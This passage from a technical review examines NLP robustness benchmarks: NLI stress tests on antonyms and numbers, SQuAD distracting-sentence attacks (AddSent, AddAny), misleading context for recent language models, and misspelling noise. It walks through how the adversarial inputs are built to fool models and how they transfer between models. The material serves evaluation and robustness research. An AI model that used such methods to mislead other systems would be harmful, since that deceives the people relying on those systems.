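MultiNLI contains few quantities, so the premises come from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra problems with worked solutions. Naik and colleagues dropped problems that had no numerical answer or needed more than three sentences to solve. They split the rest into sentences and kept the 40,000 or so that contained a number. Finally they kept only sentences naming a person, place or organisation, because the others mostly concern abstract concepts. That left about 2,500 premises, one of which is "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". Three rules turn it into three pairs:

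- For entailment, the program changes a number and puts "more than" or "less than" in front, whichever makes the statement true. Tim now has "less than 750 pounds".
- For contradiction, it does one of two things with equal probability. It changes the number and adds nothing (Tim has 400 pounds), or it keeps the number and adds the phrase (Tim has less than 350 pounds).
- For neutral, it swaps the two sentences of the entailed pair. If Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may have 350, but he may also have 200.

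The numerical reasoning set has 7,596 pairs. In a sample of 100, at least two of three annotators agreed with the label for 91% of pairs, and the annotators judged the reasoning trivial for a human in 98%. Some of the contradiction labels are debatable. For example, if 350 pounds of cement in the premise becomes 300 in the hypothesis, a strict reader could object that a man with 350 pounds does have 300.

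The rules also create a surface cue, which is where "more than" or "less than" appears. If the phrase is in the premise, the label is nearly always neutral. If it is in the hypothesis, the label is entailment two times out of three, and if there is no such phrase, the label is contradiction. A classifier that used only this cue, without comparing any numbers, would get about 83% right. Models trained on MultiNLI alone could not have learned the cue, but it makes scores harder to interpret for any model tuned on such items.

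### Scores below chance

The table gives accuracy in percent, with matched antonym pairs before the slash and mismatched pairs after it. Aspillaga and colleagues tested the transformers, and the other figures come from Naik and colleagues.

| Model | Antonyms | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 63.9 / 59.2 | 64.9 |
| XLNet | 74.7 / 70.9 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 64.6 / 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 15.1 / 19.3 | 21.2 |
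| Gated-attention BiLSTM | 11.6 / 9.3 | 30.3 |
| RiverCorners | 36.4 / 32.8 | 30.2 |
| InferSent | 14.4 / 10.2 | 28.8 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 13.2 / 9.8 | 31.3 |
| Bag of words | 6.3 / 3.6 | 30.3 |

Random guessing on 1,561 pairs would almost never score below 30%, so a score of 13% can't be bad luck. A model that scores this low must be following a rule that consistently leads to the wrong answer. Here the rule is that sentences sharing most of their words entail each other, and the sentences in an antonym pair differ by only one word. False entailments made up 80% of the stacked BiLSTM's errors on matched pairs and 99.8% of the gated-attention ensemble's. The same rule would explain why these models drifted towards neutral on the tautology tests.

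On numbers, a model that always answered "entailment" would be right a third of the time, the same as chance. The stacked BiLSTM scored only 21.2%, so it must also have misclassified many of the entailed pairs. Naik and colleagues examined the 4,337 errors it shared with the plain BiLSTM. In 78% of them, the models wrongly predicted entailment. Most of the rest were true entailments containing "more than" or "less than" that the models classified as contradictions. MultiNLI's crowdworkers had often used those phrases to write contradictions, which would explain the mistake.

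Naik and colleagues compared RiverCorners, the best of their four main systems on this test, with the gated-attention ensemble, the worst. Both systems solved the same 171 items and failed on the same 982. Of the distinct antonym pairs in the solved items, 89.8% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, against 57.2% of those in the failed items. Naik and colleagues conclude that the models learn particular opposites and generalise poorly. That seems right, though more than half of the antonym pairs in the failed items had also appeared in training, so one or two exposures evidently weren't enough. Antonyms that the ensemble recognised occurred nearly twice as often in the training data as those RiverCorners recognised.

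This was hard to predict from MultiNLI itself, where the baselines averaged 67% on pairs that annotators had tagged as involving antonyms. People who write a contradiction by hand usually change more than one word, and the extra changes can reveal the answer.

### How much better are the transformers?

The transformers do much better than the earlier models on antonyms. Aspillaga and colleagues report a gain of about 50 points, which is fair for their two baselines, but the gain over RiverCorners, which already scored 36.4%, is 27 to 38 points. They attribute the improvement to pre-training on large and varied text. Since the ceiling is near 86%, XLNet's 74.7% may be closer to human performance than it looks.

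The overall scores on the numerical test hide large differences between labels. XLNet got 90% of the entailed pairs right, and RoBERTa got 89% of the neutral ones. Since the three labels are equally common, XLNet's overall score of 63.9% means that it averaged only about 51% on the other two labels. RoBERTa averaged about 53% on its other two. Aspillaga and colleagues infer that the models follow different strategies. XLNet's looks like a milder form of the old preference for entailment. RoBERTa's is odd, but if its entailment and neutral labels were swapped, which could explain its reversed errors on the tautology tests, then it was also strongest on entailment here, like XLNet.

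The models' ranking on numbers is not reliable. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet ten times each, changing only the random seed. Scores on MultiNLI hardly changed, but on the numerical test the best and worst runs differed by about 10 points. Aspillaga and colleagues give one score per model, and their best and worst models on numbers differ by 8 points.

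The reason is that the items are so similar. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets item $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. Over repeated training runs, the variance of the accuracy on $N$ items is

$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \text{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j} \text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

Zhou and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.76 points for BERT on the numerical test. If the items were independent, only the left-hand sum would remain, and the standard deviation would be 0.33 points. A retrained model gets pairs built by the same rule right or wrong together, so for predicting its accuracy, the 7,596 pairs are worth about 60 independent ones. The antonym test is much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.89 points for BERT, so XLNet's ten-point lead there is probably not due to the random seed.

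### Looking at the attention weights

Aspillaga and colleagues also examined attention in the transformers, using one sentence pair from each test. Each model has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers (a head is one of the parallel attention operations). In the antonym pair, one sentence had "waking up" and the other had "sleeping up", and they looked for heads that clearly linked "waking" and "sleeping". They report that 2.86% of heads did so in XLNet, 2.60% in RoBERTa and 1.56% in BERT, which correspond to 11, 10 and 6 heads. Most of the remaining attention went to separators or was spread over the whole sentence.

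In the numerical pair, the premise gives Bob's average as "more than 48" and the hypothesis gives it as 78, so the correct answer is neutral. The expected link between the phrase and the numbers appeared in 20 attention heads of XLNet, 17 of RoBERTa and 5 of BERT, but all three models answered "contradiction".

This is weak evidence. XLNet had the pattern in 20 heads and was still wrong, so the pattern doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and nobody knows how many heads a correct answer requires. When two sentences differ in a single word, a head that only matches corresponding positions will link the differing words whether they are antonyms, synonyms or unrelated. The "sleeping up" pair is also a poor example of antonymy because the phrase isn't English. A better test would be to switch off the suspected heads over hundreds of pairs and check whether accuracy falls on antonyms but not on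 synonyms.

### Harder numbers and more training data

In *EQUATE*, Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) combined the numerical stress test with four other sets, drawn from news articles, Reddit headlines, older entailment data and arithmetic problems. They also wrote Q-REAS, a program that extracts the quantities, matches those with compatible units, and checks whether the number in the hypothesis follows by comparison or simple arithmetic. It does no deep language processing. Q-REAS scored 63.3% on the numerical stress test, about the same as RoBERTa and XLNet a year later. The BERT model in the study scored 36.9%. It was probably the smaller version, as its MultiNLI accuracy was 83.8%.

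The order reversed on news text, where BERT scored 72.8% and Q-REAS 61.1%. One item requires recognizing that suspects aged 16 and 17 are "two teen suspects", which takes more than arithmetic. But the neural models weren't necessarily using the numbers there either. Ravichander and colleagues took 218 entailed news pairs and altered a quantity in the hypothesis, for example changing the number of deaths in a crash from 79 to 80. The accuracy of GPT, an early OpenAI transformer and their best neural model, fell from 72% to 51%, while that of Q-REAS rose from 75% to 98%.

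More varied training data helped a great deal. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that fooled a model, and added the resulting pairs (ANLI) to the training set. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI plus two other standard collections scored 81.6% on matched antonyms and 62.1% on numbers. With ANLI added, RoBERTa scored 85.9% and 80.6%, and XLNet scored 88.2% and 85.4%. The standard data alone lifted RoBERTa well above its 63.9% on antonyms, but its score on numbers improved only with ANLI. This fits the content of ANLI, where over 30% of the development items from the first two rounds depended on numbers or quantities.

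XLNet's 88.2% on antonyms is slightly above the share of antonym labels that annotators accepted. Sampling error could explain that, and so could a tendency to answer "contradiction" whenever one word differs. Its 85.4% on numbers is barely above what a model could score using only the position of "more than" and "less than". Nie and colleagues also tuned their models on development portions of the stress tests, which can inflate scores. When Zhou and colleagues chose BERT checkpoints in a similar way, the average score on numbers rose from 41% to 48%.

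### Current models

There appear to be no published scores on the two original sets for models from 2025 or 2026. Related tests suggest that neutral pairs were still hard for models in 2025. Large language models scored between 71% and 91% on the statements about mathematics in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025). Most got over 90% of the contradictions right, but Llama-3 got only 48% of the neutral pairs right.

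Explicit calculation seems to help with numbers. *D-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) examined 78 clinical inference items containing numbers. Gemini got 13 wrong, Claude 14 and GPT-3.5 21. When a model wrote out its arithmetic, the result was generally reliable. Outside NLI, *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 90% on a set of number problems, while three models without that ability got 58% to 63%. Stronger systems have since replaced all of these, so the scores are best treated as a lower bound on what is possible now.

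Recent work on antonyms examines what models represent, not how they label sentence pairs. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. The classifiers could identify antonyms even in small models, and almost perfectly in Llama 3.1, although the overall similarity between word vectors barely distinguished antonyms from synonyms. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that a baseline that gives each word the same vector in every context beat three language models at antonymy. Its explanation is that antonymy depends heavily on the specific pair of words, which agrees with the 2018 finding that models did best on opposites that had appeared in their training data.

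## Can they find the answer when the passage contains a distracting sentence?

Adding one distracting sentence to the end of a passage made every model tested by Jia and Liang (2017) and Aspillaga and colleagues (2020) miss answers it would otherwise find. In Jia and Liang's tests, the average F1 score of sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when each system received the most damaging of several sentences. In Aspillaga and colleagues' tests, the exact-match scores of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa fell by 24 to 27 points with the most damaging sentence and by 16 to 18 points with a random one. Human F1 scores fell by about 3 points with a random sentence.

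### How AddSent builds a distracting sentence

Jia and Liang call their main procedure AddSent. They explain it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
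2. The program chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer. The real answer here counts only as a proper noun, for which the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the statement, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer. Up to five sentences remain.

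AddSent then adds each remaining sentence to the passage in turn, runs the model, and keeps the sentence that produces the worst answer. If the first step changes no words, or if the crowdworkers reject every sentence, the original example stays in the test unaltered. The published averages include these unaltered examples, so they somewhat understate the drop in performance on the altered ones.

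Jia and Liang read 100 altered passages on which the BiDAF ensemble had failed. In one, the distracting sentence replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and contradicted the correct answer. They also found seven small grammar mistakes, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

### AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

The other three procedures differ in what they add and in how much they use the model under test.

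| Procedure | Added text | Use of the model under test |
|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | one approved sentence, picked at random | none |
| AddSent | the approved sentence that gives the worst answer | one run per sentence |
| AddAny | ten words, drawn from common words and the question | up to thousands of runs, with answer probabilities |
| AddCommon | ten common words | same as AddAny |

AddAny starts with ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. At each position it tries twenty random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that most reduces the model's expected score,

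$$\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid p + s, q)\, F_1(\hat{a}, a)$$

where $s$ is the current string of ten words, $P$ is the probability the model gives to each possible answer $\hat{a}$, and $a$ is the correct answer. The probabilities guide the search. Most single-word changes leave the model's top answer as it was, but they may still make that answer less probable. The search stops when the top answer has no words in common with the correct one, or after six passes.

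The result is gibberish full of question words. AddCommon runs the same search without the question's words, to test whether a model also fails when the added text doesn't repeat them.

### What the 2017 systems lost

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. The table gives F1 scores. The AddOneSent average for all sixteen systems is calculated from their individual scores.

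| Test | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble | Average of sixteen | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | – | – |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | – | – |

Most of the drop in human scores from 92.6 to 79.5 comes from the way AddSent picks the worst case, not from the added sentences misleading people. Three crowdworkers answered the question for each version of a passage, and the majority answer counted. AddSent then kept the worst result from up to five versions. A model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its worst result comes from the most harmful sentence. People also make random mistakes, and the worst of five results will often include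 one.

Suppose a group of three gets a question wrong with probability $e$ for reasons unrelated to the added sentence. The chance that at least one of five groups gets it wrong is

$$1 - (1 - e)^5$$

People scored 7.4 points below perfect on the unaltered passages. With $e$ at 7.4%, the formula gives 32%, so their score could have dropped to about 68 even if nobody had read the added sentences. They scored higher than that, presumably because many passages had fewer than five versions and because every group missed the same hard questions.

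AddOneSent avoids the problem by using one version per passage, so its human score is fairer. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost 28.8 on average.

Among questions that people got right on the original passage but wrong once the distracting sentence was added, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from that sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models in the table.

The models did better when the passage repeated the question's wording. The passage contained four consecutive words of the question in 41.5% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble kept its correct answer, and in 21.0% of the cases where it failed. The models also did better on short questions, with those of up to eight words making up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures. Changing one word of a short question can remove most of its resemblance to the distracting sentence, whereas a long question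 still shares nearly all of its words with that sentence.

One would expect both patterns from a system that picks the phrase surrounded by the most words from the question. In one case the question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

### What the transformers lost

Aspillaga and colleagues report exact match in percent.

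| Model | Unaltered | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny, lowest | AddCommon, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 64.6 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 79.9 |
| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 26.1 | 44.7 |

The last two columns of the table above differ from the study's own summary because they use the actual lowest scores. Aspillaga and colleagues ran each model on four sets of AddAny sentences and four of AddCommon sentences. Their summary figures are averages, or very close to them, although they are described as the worst of the four results. For BERT on AddAny, the summary gives 71.4, but the lowest score in the detailed results is 68.8.

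Under AddOneSent, the relative drop is 18.1% for RoBERTa, 20.5% for XLNet, 21.7% for BERT and 50.7% for Match-LSTM. Chance accuracy is close to zero, so these figures don't make the weaker model look more robust than it is, and the transformers' advantage on this test is real.

The transformers' advantage is probably smaller than the comparison with Match-LSTM suggests. Of the sixteen systems from 2017, only a logistic regression model did worse than the single Match-LSTM on passages with distracting sentences. The best was Mnemonic Reader, whose F1 score fell from 78.5 to 56.0 under AddOneSent, a relative drop of 28.7%. Jia and Liang suggest that a layer linking distant parts of the passage helped it gather all the evidence for the right answer. That would fit the transformers' results too, since self-attention also links distant parts of a passage, but neither study tested the idea.

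Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that a model that is better at the main task is also more robust. Under AddOneSent, their four models rank in the same order as on the main task, but RoBERTa and XLNet tie under AddSent, and XLNet is ahead under AddAny. The rule holds only quite loosely across more systems. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) lists ordinary and AddSent F1 scores for over 90 systems. Conductor-net scored 81.9 on SQuAD and 53.5 under AddSent, while the MEMEN ensemble scored 82.7 and 36.3. Ranking the systems by AddSent instead of SQuAD moves Conductor-net up 33 places. A large gap in ordinary accuracy probably does indicate a difference in robustness, but a gap of a point or two evidently doesn't.

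### Do sentences chosen against one model work on another?

AddSent's sentences transferred well between models. Jia and Liang chose sentences against each of their four main systems and tested them on the other three. The average F1 score was 36.1, compared with 31.3 when each system was tested on the sentences chosen against it and 43.4 with random ones. AddAny's gibberish transferred poorly, reducing the targeted system to 6.7 on average but leaving the others at 51.0.

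Aspillaga and colleagues extended the experiment to transformers. In the next table, each row is a set of distracting sentences chosen or generated to mislead one model, and each column gives one tested model's exact match scores.

| Sentences aimed at | Match-LSTM | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AddSent** | | | | |
| Match-LSTM | 24.8 | 62.8 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 24.2 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 68.0 |
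| BiDAF | 25.7 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 25.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 67.6 |
| BERT, smaller version | 26.3 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| BERT | 26.9 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 66.0 |
| XLNet | 27.1 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 66.6 |
| RoBERTa | 27.6 | 60.9 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| **AddAny** | | | | |
| Match-LSTM | 38.3 | 73.8 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Match-LSTM ensemble | 26.1 | 70.7 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| BiDAF | 43.8 | 72.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
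| BiDAF ensemble | 34.7 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 76.3 |

RoBERTa scores 66.0 to 68.0 on AddSent sentences aimed at other models and 61.5 on those aimed at itself. BERT shows a similar gap. XLNet scores only 1.2 points lower on sentences aimed at itself than on those aimed at BERT. Sentences aimed at any one model are also harder for the others than random sentences are, so the models share some weaknesses.

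The AddSent comparison slightly understates the transformers' lead over Match-LSTM, because the transformers were tested on their own worst-case sentences and Match-LSTM apparently was not. If AddSent picks the worst sentence for a model, no other choice from the same candidates can give that model a lower score. Yet Match-LSTM scores 24.8 on the sentences chosen for it and 24.2 on those chosen for the ensemble. The likely reason is that Aspillaga and colleagues had to retrain Match-LSTM, because the original weights were unavailable, and tested it on sentences chosen against the 2017 version.

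The AddAny and AddCommon comparisons have a more serious flaw. The searches that produced the distracting strings ran only against recurrent models. The transformers' small drops in score therefore show that they resist gibberish made for other systems, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than resisting gibberish made for them would be. Aspillaga and colleagues describe these procedures as very model-specific.

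The Match-LSTM results show how specific the strings are to the model they target. The strings that lowered the original Match-LSTM's F1 score to 7.6 left the retrained one with an exact match score of 38.3, and its F1 would be higher. Retraining the same architecture was enough to avoid most of the damage. A search aimed at BERT or RoBERTa might well have found strings that hurt them badly, since all four 2017 targets ended with F1 scores below 12, but the study did not include one.

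The transferred strings still allow a fair comparison, because they were not generated to fool the retrained Match-LSTM either. On the four AddAny sets, it keeps 43% to 72% of its score on unaltered passages, while the transformers keep 83% to 93%.

### BiDAF's scores are on a different scale

Aspillaga and colleagues list eleven BiDAF results that match F1 scores from Jia and Liang to one decimal place. They are 75.5 on the unaltered data, 45.7 for AddOneSent, 34.3 for AddSent, 4.8 for AddAny, 41.7 for AddCommon and six transfer scores.

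According to the appendix, both recurrent columns come from new runs of the official code, with results slightly different from the original. The Match-LSTM column is consistent with this. But the BiDAF column's eleven exact match scores are identical to the F1 scores published in the 2017 paper. A new run would be very unlikely to produce this match, so the column was most likely taken directly from that paper.

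*FusionNet* (2017) reports that the Match-LSTM ensemble scores 34.8 exact match and 41.8 F1 on AddOneSent, a difference of 7 points between the two measures.

The mix-up affects the claims in the 2020 study's text that non-transformer models lose more than 39.5% under AddOneSent and more than 54.6% under AddSent. Both figures are BiDAF's relative drops in F1, whereas Match-LSTM's drops of 50.7% and 59.2% are in exact match. F1 tends to fall less than exact match because a wrong answer can still earn credit for a shared word. Under AddOneSent, for instance, the original Match-LSTM lost 45.4% of its F1 score, while the retrained one lost 50.7% of its exact match score. BiDAF's drop in exact match was therefore probably larger than 39.5%, and correcting the error would widen the transformers' lead.

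### Wrong with 99.9% certainty

Aspillaga and colleagues looked closely at one failure. The question was "What company took over Edison Machine works?", and the passage gave the answer, General Electric. The added sentence was "Stark Industries took over Calpine Device Well." All three transformers answered "Stark Industries", although the sentence shares only the words "took over" with the question. XLNet gave the wrong answer a probability of 43.3%, BERT 75.5% and RoBERTa 99.9%.

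RoBERTa gave its wrong answer a probability of 99.9%, which left 0.1% for all the other spans in the passage combined, including "General Electric". A user who relied on the probability to catch doubtful answers would have accepted this one. RoBERTa also had the best ordinary accuracy of the three models, which Aspillaga and colleagues take as a sign that higher accuracy makes models more robust on average, but not in every case. The study does not report RoBERTa's average probability over all of its wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the model is generally overconfident on distracting sentences.

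They also found that 60% of attention heads in RoBERTa, 52% in XLNet and 30% in BERT focused on the wrong answer. These percentages are a poor guide to certainty, since BERT had far fewer such heads than XLNet and was much more certain.

### Misleading context in current models

AddSent is still used, mostly on small models. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), a small study, tested ELECTRA-base, a transformer with 110 million parameters. Before any retraining on distracting sentences, the model's exact match score fell from 85.5 on SQuAD to 68.9 on AddSent. No AddSent scores seem to exist for the large language models of 2025 and 2026, but several studies have given such models other kinds of misleading context.

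The closest test is in *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short contexts. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, one context gives the correct figure, another correctly gives the figure for 2016, and the third falsely gives the 2016 figure as the one for 2015. The true statement about 2016 corresponds to AddSent's distracting sentence because it resembles the question without answering it.

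Wang and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions each model could already answer from memory. The table shows how often, in percent, the models switched to the wrong answer that the misleading context supported.

| Misleading context | Alone | Together with the right statement |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another person or thing, time or place | 29.3 | 0.9 |
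| False | 75.4 | 21.0 |

An AddSent passage always contains the right answer, so the 0.9% figure is the one to compare with AddSent results. It is much smaller than the transformers' losses in 2020, and current models may well be better at handling distracting text. But this test is also easier than AddSent. The models could already answer the questions without the statements, the input was two short statements instead of a paragraph, and each statement gave its date or place explicitly. Nobody chose the statements to mislead a particular model, either. Wang and colleagues tested no large commercial models, and they switched off the extended reasoning of the Qwen3 models.

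The old weakness is clearer when the right statement is missing. In a separate task, the models recognised only 62.4% of the true but irrelevant statements as not applying to the question. They still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions where they had recognised the mismatch, so failing to notice it can't be the whole explanation. Errors were most common (73.6%) when the statement was about a different person or thing with the same name. Those questions all came from one source, so its wording may be partly responsible.

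Larger models can still score much lower when the distractors are longer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added whole documents to questions from three retrieval benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG and from 87.3% to 37.4% on Musique when the documents looked relevant but weren't, though only from 65.6% to 64.0% on SealQA. Random documents lowered its score by at most 3 points on any of the three, so for this model, as under AddSent, most of the drop comes from the distractors' resemblance to the question.

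The size of the effect is hard to predict. The open model gpt-oss-120b lost 4.6 points on MultihopRAG but 22.8 on SealQA, the reverse of Gemini's pattern. Lee and colleagues count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the accuracy of a single attempt may be lower than these figures. Their distractors are much longer than one sentence, and the questions often require combining several documents, so a model that fails these tests might still pass AddSent.

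Other recent tests are less closely related because they ask models to recall facts instead of finding them in a passage. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed sentences before simple prompts given to small open models. When the prompt was "The capital of Germany is", an unrelated sentence about computers performing simulations lowered the raw score of "Berlin" by 2.3, making it about ten times less likely relative to any word whose score stayed the same. Adding "The capital of France is Paris" instead raised the score by 1.8. AddSent uses this kind of sentence to mislead models, but when there is no passage to search, it seems to work as a helpful example of the task.

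*When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tests larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on questions about public companies. It also measures how often added context replaces an answer the model got right without context. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 13.56% when the prompt pushed it away from the real facts, and larger Qwen3 models did no better than smaller ones at resisting such prompts. Most of that effect came from worked examples in the prompt that followed a false rule. A model that copies such examples may be doing what the user seems to want, which is a different failure from picking Stark Industries out of a paragraph about General Electric.

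## How much do misspelled and scrambled words hurt?

One misspelled word in the hypothesis lowered the transformers' accuracy on matched NLI pairs by 4.7 to 6.5 percentage points. Misspelling the words of a SQuAD passage lowered their exact match scores by 28 to 59 points, depending on the kind of error. Shuffling all the letters of every word reduced those scores to between 3 and 6%. The two tests alter very different amounts of text, so these results don't show that question answering is more sensitive to spelling than NLI.

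### One misspelled word in the hypothesis

For the NLI test, Naik and colleagues changed one randomly chosen word in the hypothesis and left the premise alone. They either swapped two adjacent letters in the word or replaced one letter with a neighbouring one on an English keyboard. They report no human check of the labels, although a swap can produce a different real word, such as "form" for "from".

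The published scores probably come from altering only nouns and adjectives, a narrower test than this description suggests. For the four main systems, they are identical to the scores an appendix reports for that test. The choice of words makes little difference, since altering only conjunctions, pronouns and articles gave scores within two points of these.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with matched before the slash and mismatched after it. It also gives above-chance retention on matched pairs, calculated from the published scores.

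| Model | Unaltered | One word misspelled | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 / 89.7 | 85.3 / 85.7 | 91.7 |
| XLNet | 89.2 / 89.1 | 83.5 / 83.7 | 89.8 |
| BERT | 86.0 / 86.1 | 79.5 / 79.8 | 87.7 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 / 74.8 | 51.1 / 49.8 | 43.5 |
| Gated-attention BiLSTM | 73.7 / 72.8 | 68.3 / 69.1 | 86.6 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 / 71.6 | 66.6 / 67.0 | 87.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 / 70.6 | 58.3 / 59.4 | 67.5 |
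| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2 / 70.8 | 65.0 / 65.1 | 85.9 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 / 64.2 | 60.3 / 60.6 | 89.4 |

Aspillaga and colleagues write that the transformers lost 2 to 5 points, but their table shows losses of 4.7 to 6.5 on matched pairs and 4.0 to 6.3 on mismatched ones. They suggest that self-attention is very effective at recovering the meaning of the damaged sentence. This test is poor evidence for that, because the bag-of-words model has no attention, yet it lost only 3.2 points and retained more of its score than BERT did. The plain BiLSTM lost 5.2 points.

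The stacked BiLSTM lost 23.1 points and InferSent lost 12.0. Naik and colleagues attribute these drops to the models' reliance on word embeddings, which store one vector for each known word. A misspelled word usually has no vector, so the model treats it as unknown and loses whatever the word contributed. The gated-attention ensemble uses letter-based vectors, so a misspelled word can still resemble the original.

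RiverCorners, the plain BiLSTM and the bag of words depend on word embeddings too, but they average or add up their vectors. If a sentence has $n$ words with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and a misspelling changes only $h_k$ to $h'_k$, the average moves by

$$\frac{h'_k - h_k}{n}$$

When a model averages its word vectors, one misspelled word in a ten-word hypothesis moves the average by only a tenth of the change to that word's vector. This dilution is only partial in a BiLSTM, where an unknown word also affects the states of its neighbours. InferSent instead keeps the largest value in each position of the vectors, so one odd word can determine several positions alone. This explanation fits the scores, but Naik and colleagues did not test it by changing only the pooling.

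### Five ways to damage a whole passage

For SQuAD, Aspillaga and colleagues borrowed five kinds of noise from Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They applied one kind at a time throughout the passage and left the question clean. Applied to the word "expression", the five work like this:

- Natural errors replace the word with a mistake that people have actually made, such as "expresion", if the collection of errors contains one.
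- A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters: "exrpession".
- A middle shuffle reorders everything between the first and last letters: "esroxiespn".
- A keyboard typo replaces one letter with an adjacent key: "exprwssion".
- A full shuffle reorders all the letters: "rsnixpoees".

The table gives exact match in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | Natural errors | Swap | Middle shuffle | Keyboard typo | Full shuffle |
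|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 54.9 | 46.1 | 32.2 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 57.4 | 43.0 | 31.9 | 27.2 | 4.4 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 47.7 | 33.8 | 28.6 | 23.1 | 5.5 |
| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

In one published example, the question is who received command of the Mongol forces against the Jin dynasty. After a middle shuffle, the passage has "cmmnoad of the Monogl focres angisat the Jin dytasny". The reference answer is also shuffled, so the model has to return "Maluqi" instead of "Muqali". Most of the question's content words no longer appear in the passage in the same form, so a model that relies on matching words has little to use.

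The transformers' advantage over Match-LSTM depends on the kind of error. With natural errors, the transformers lose 33% to 42% of their original scores, while Match-LSTM loses 68%. With the middle shuffle, the losses are almost equal, at 63% to 65% for the transformers and 67% for Match-LSTM.

The full shuffle is so hard that all four models score between 3.3% and 5.5%, too close to zero for a difference of a point or two to show greater robustness. RoBERTa, the best on clean text, scores lowest. These results still contradict the claim by Aspillaga and colleagues that the transformers are the most robust in every case.

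They also describe swaps as only slightly easier than the middle shuffle. That is true of BERT, where the gap is 5.2 points, but the gap is 13.9 points for RoBERTa and 11.1 for XLNet. Match-LSTM does better on the middle shuffle, probably because shuffling sometimes leaves a word unchanged. In the Mongol passage, "given", "were" and "idea" are unchanged, along with five other words of four or more letters. A swap changes a word unless the two letters are the same. If the model treats any unfamiliar spelling as an unknown word, the number of altered words matters more than how badly each one is scrambled.

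Natural errors are the mildest of the five. Aspillaga and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, since the training data presumably included common misspellings. But this test may simply have altered fewer words, because it could replace a word only if the collection held an error for it. Belinkov and Bisk found errors for just 40% to 51% of the words in their French, German and Czech test texts. Aspillaga and colleagues cite the same collections but give no coverage figure for English.

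### How a typo breaks a word into fragments

BERT processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, not letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these tokens. Common words are single tokens, and the tokeniser splits other words into pieces. BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what remains. Several examples come from *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020), and the last one comes from *Adv-BERT* (2020).

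| Word in the text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| nature | nature |
| natuee | nat + ue + e |
| rather | rather |
| rathee | rat + hee |
| communicates | communicate + s |
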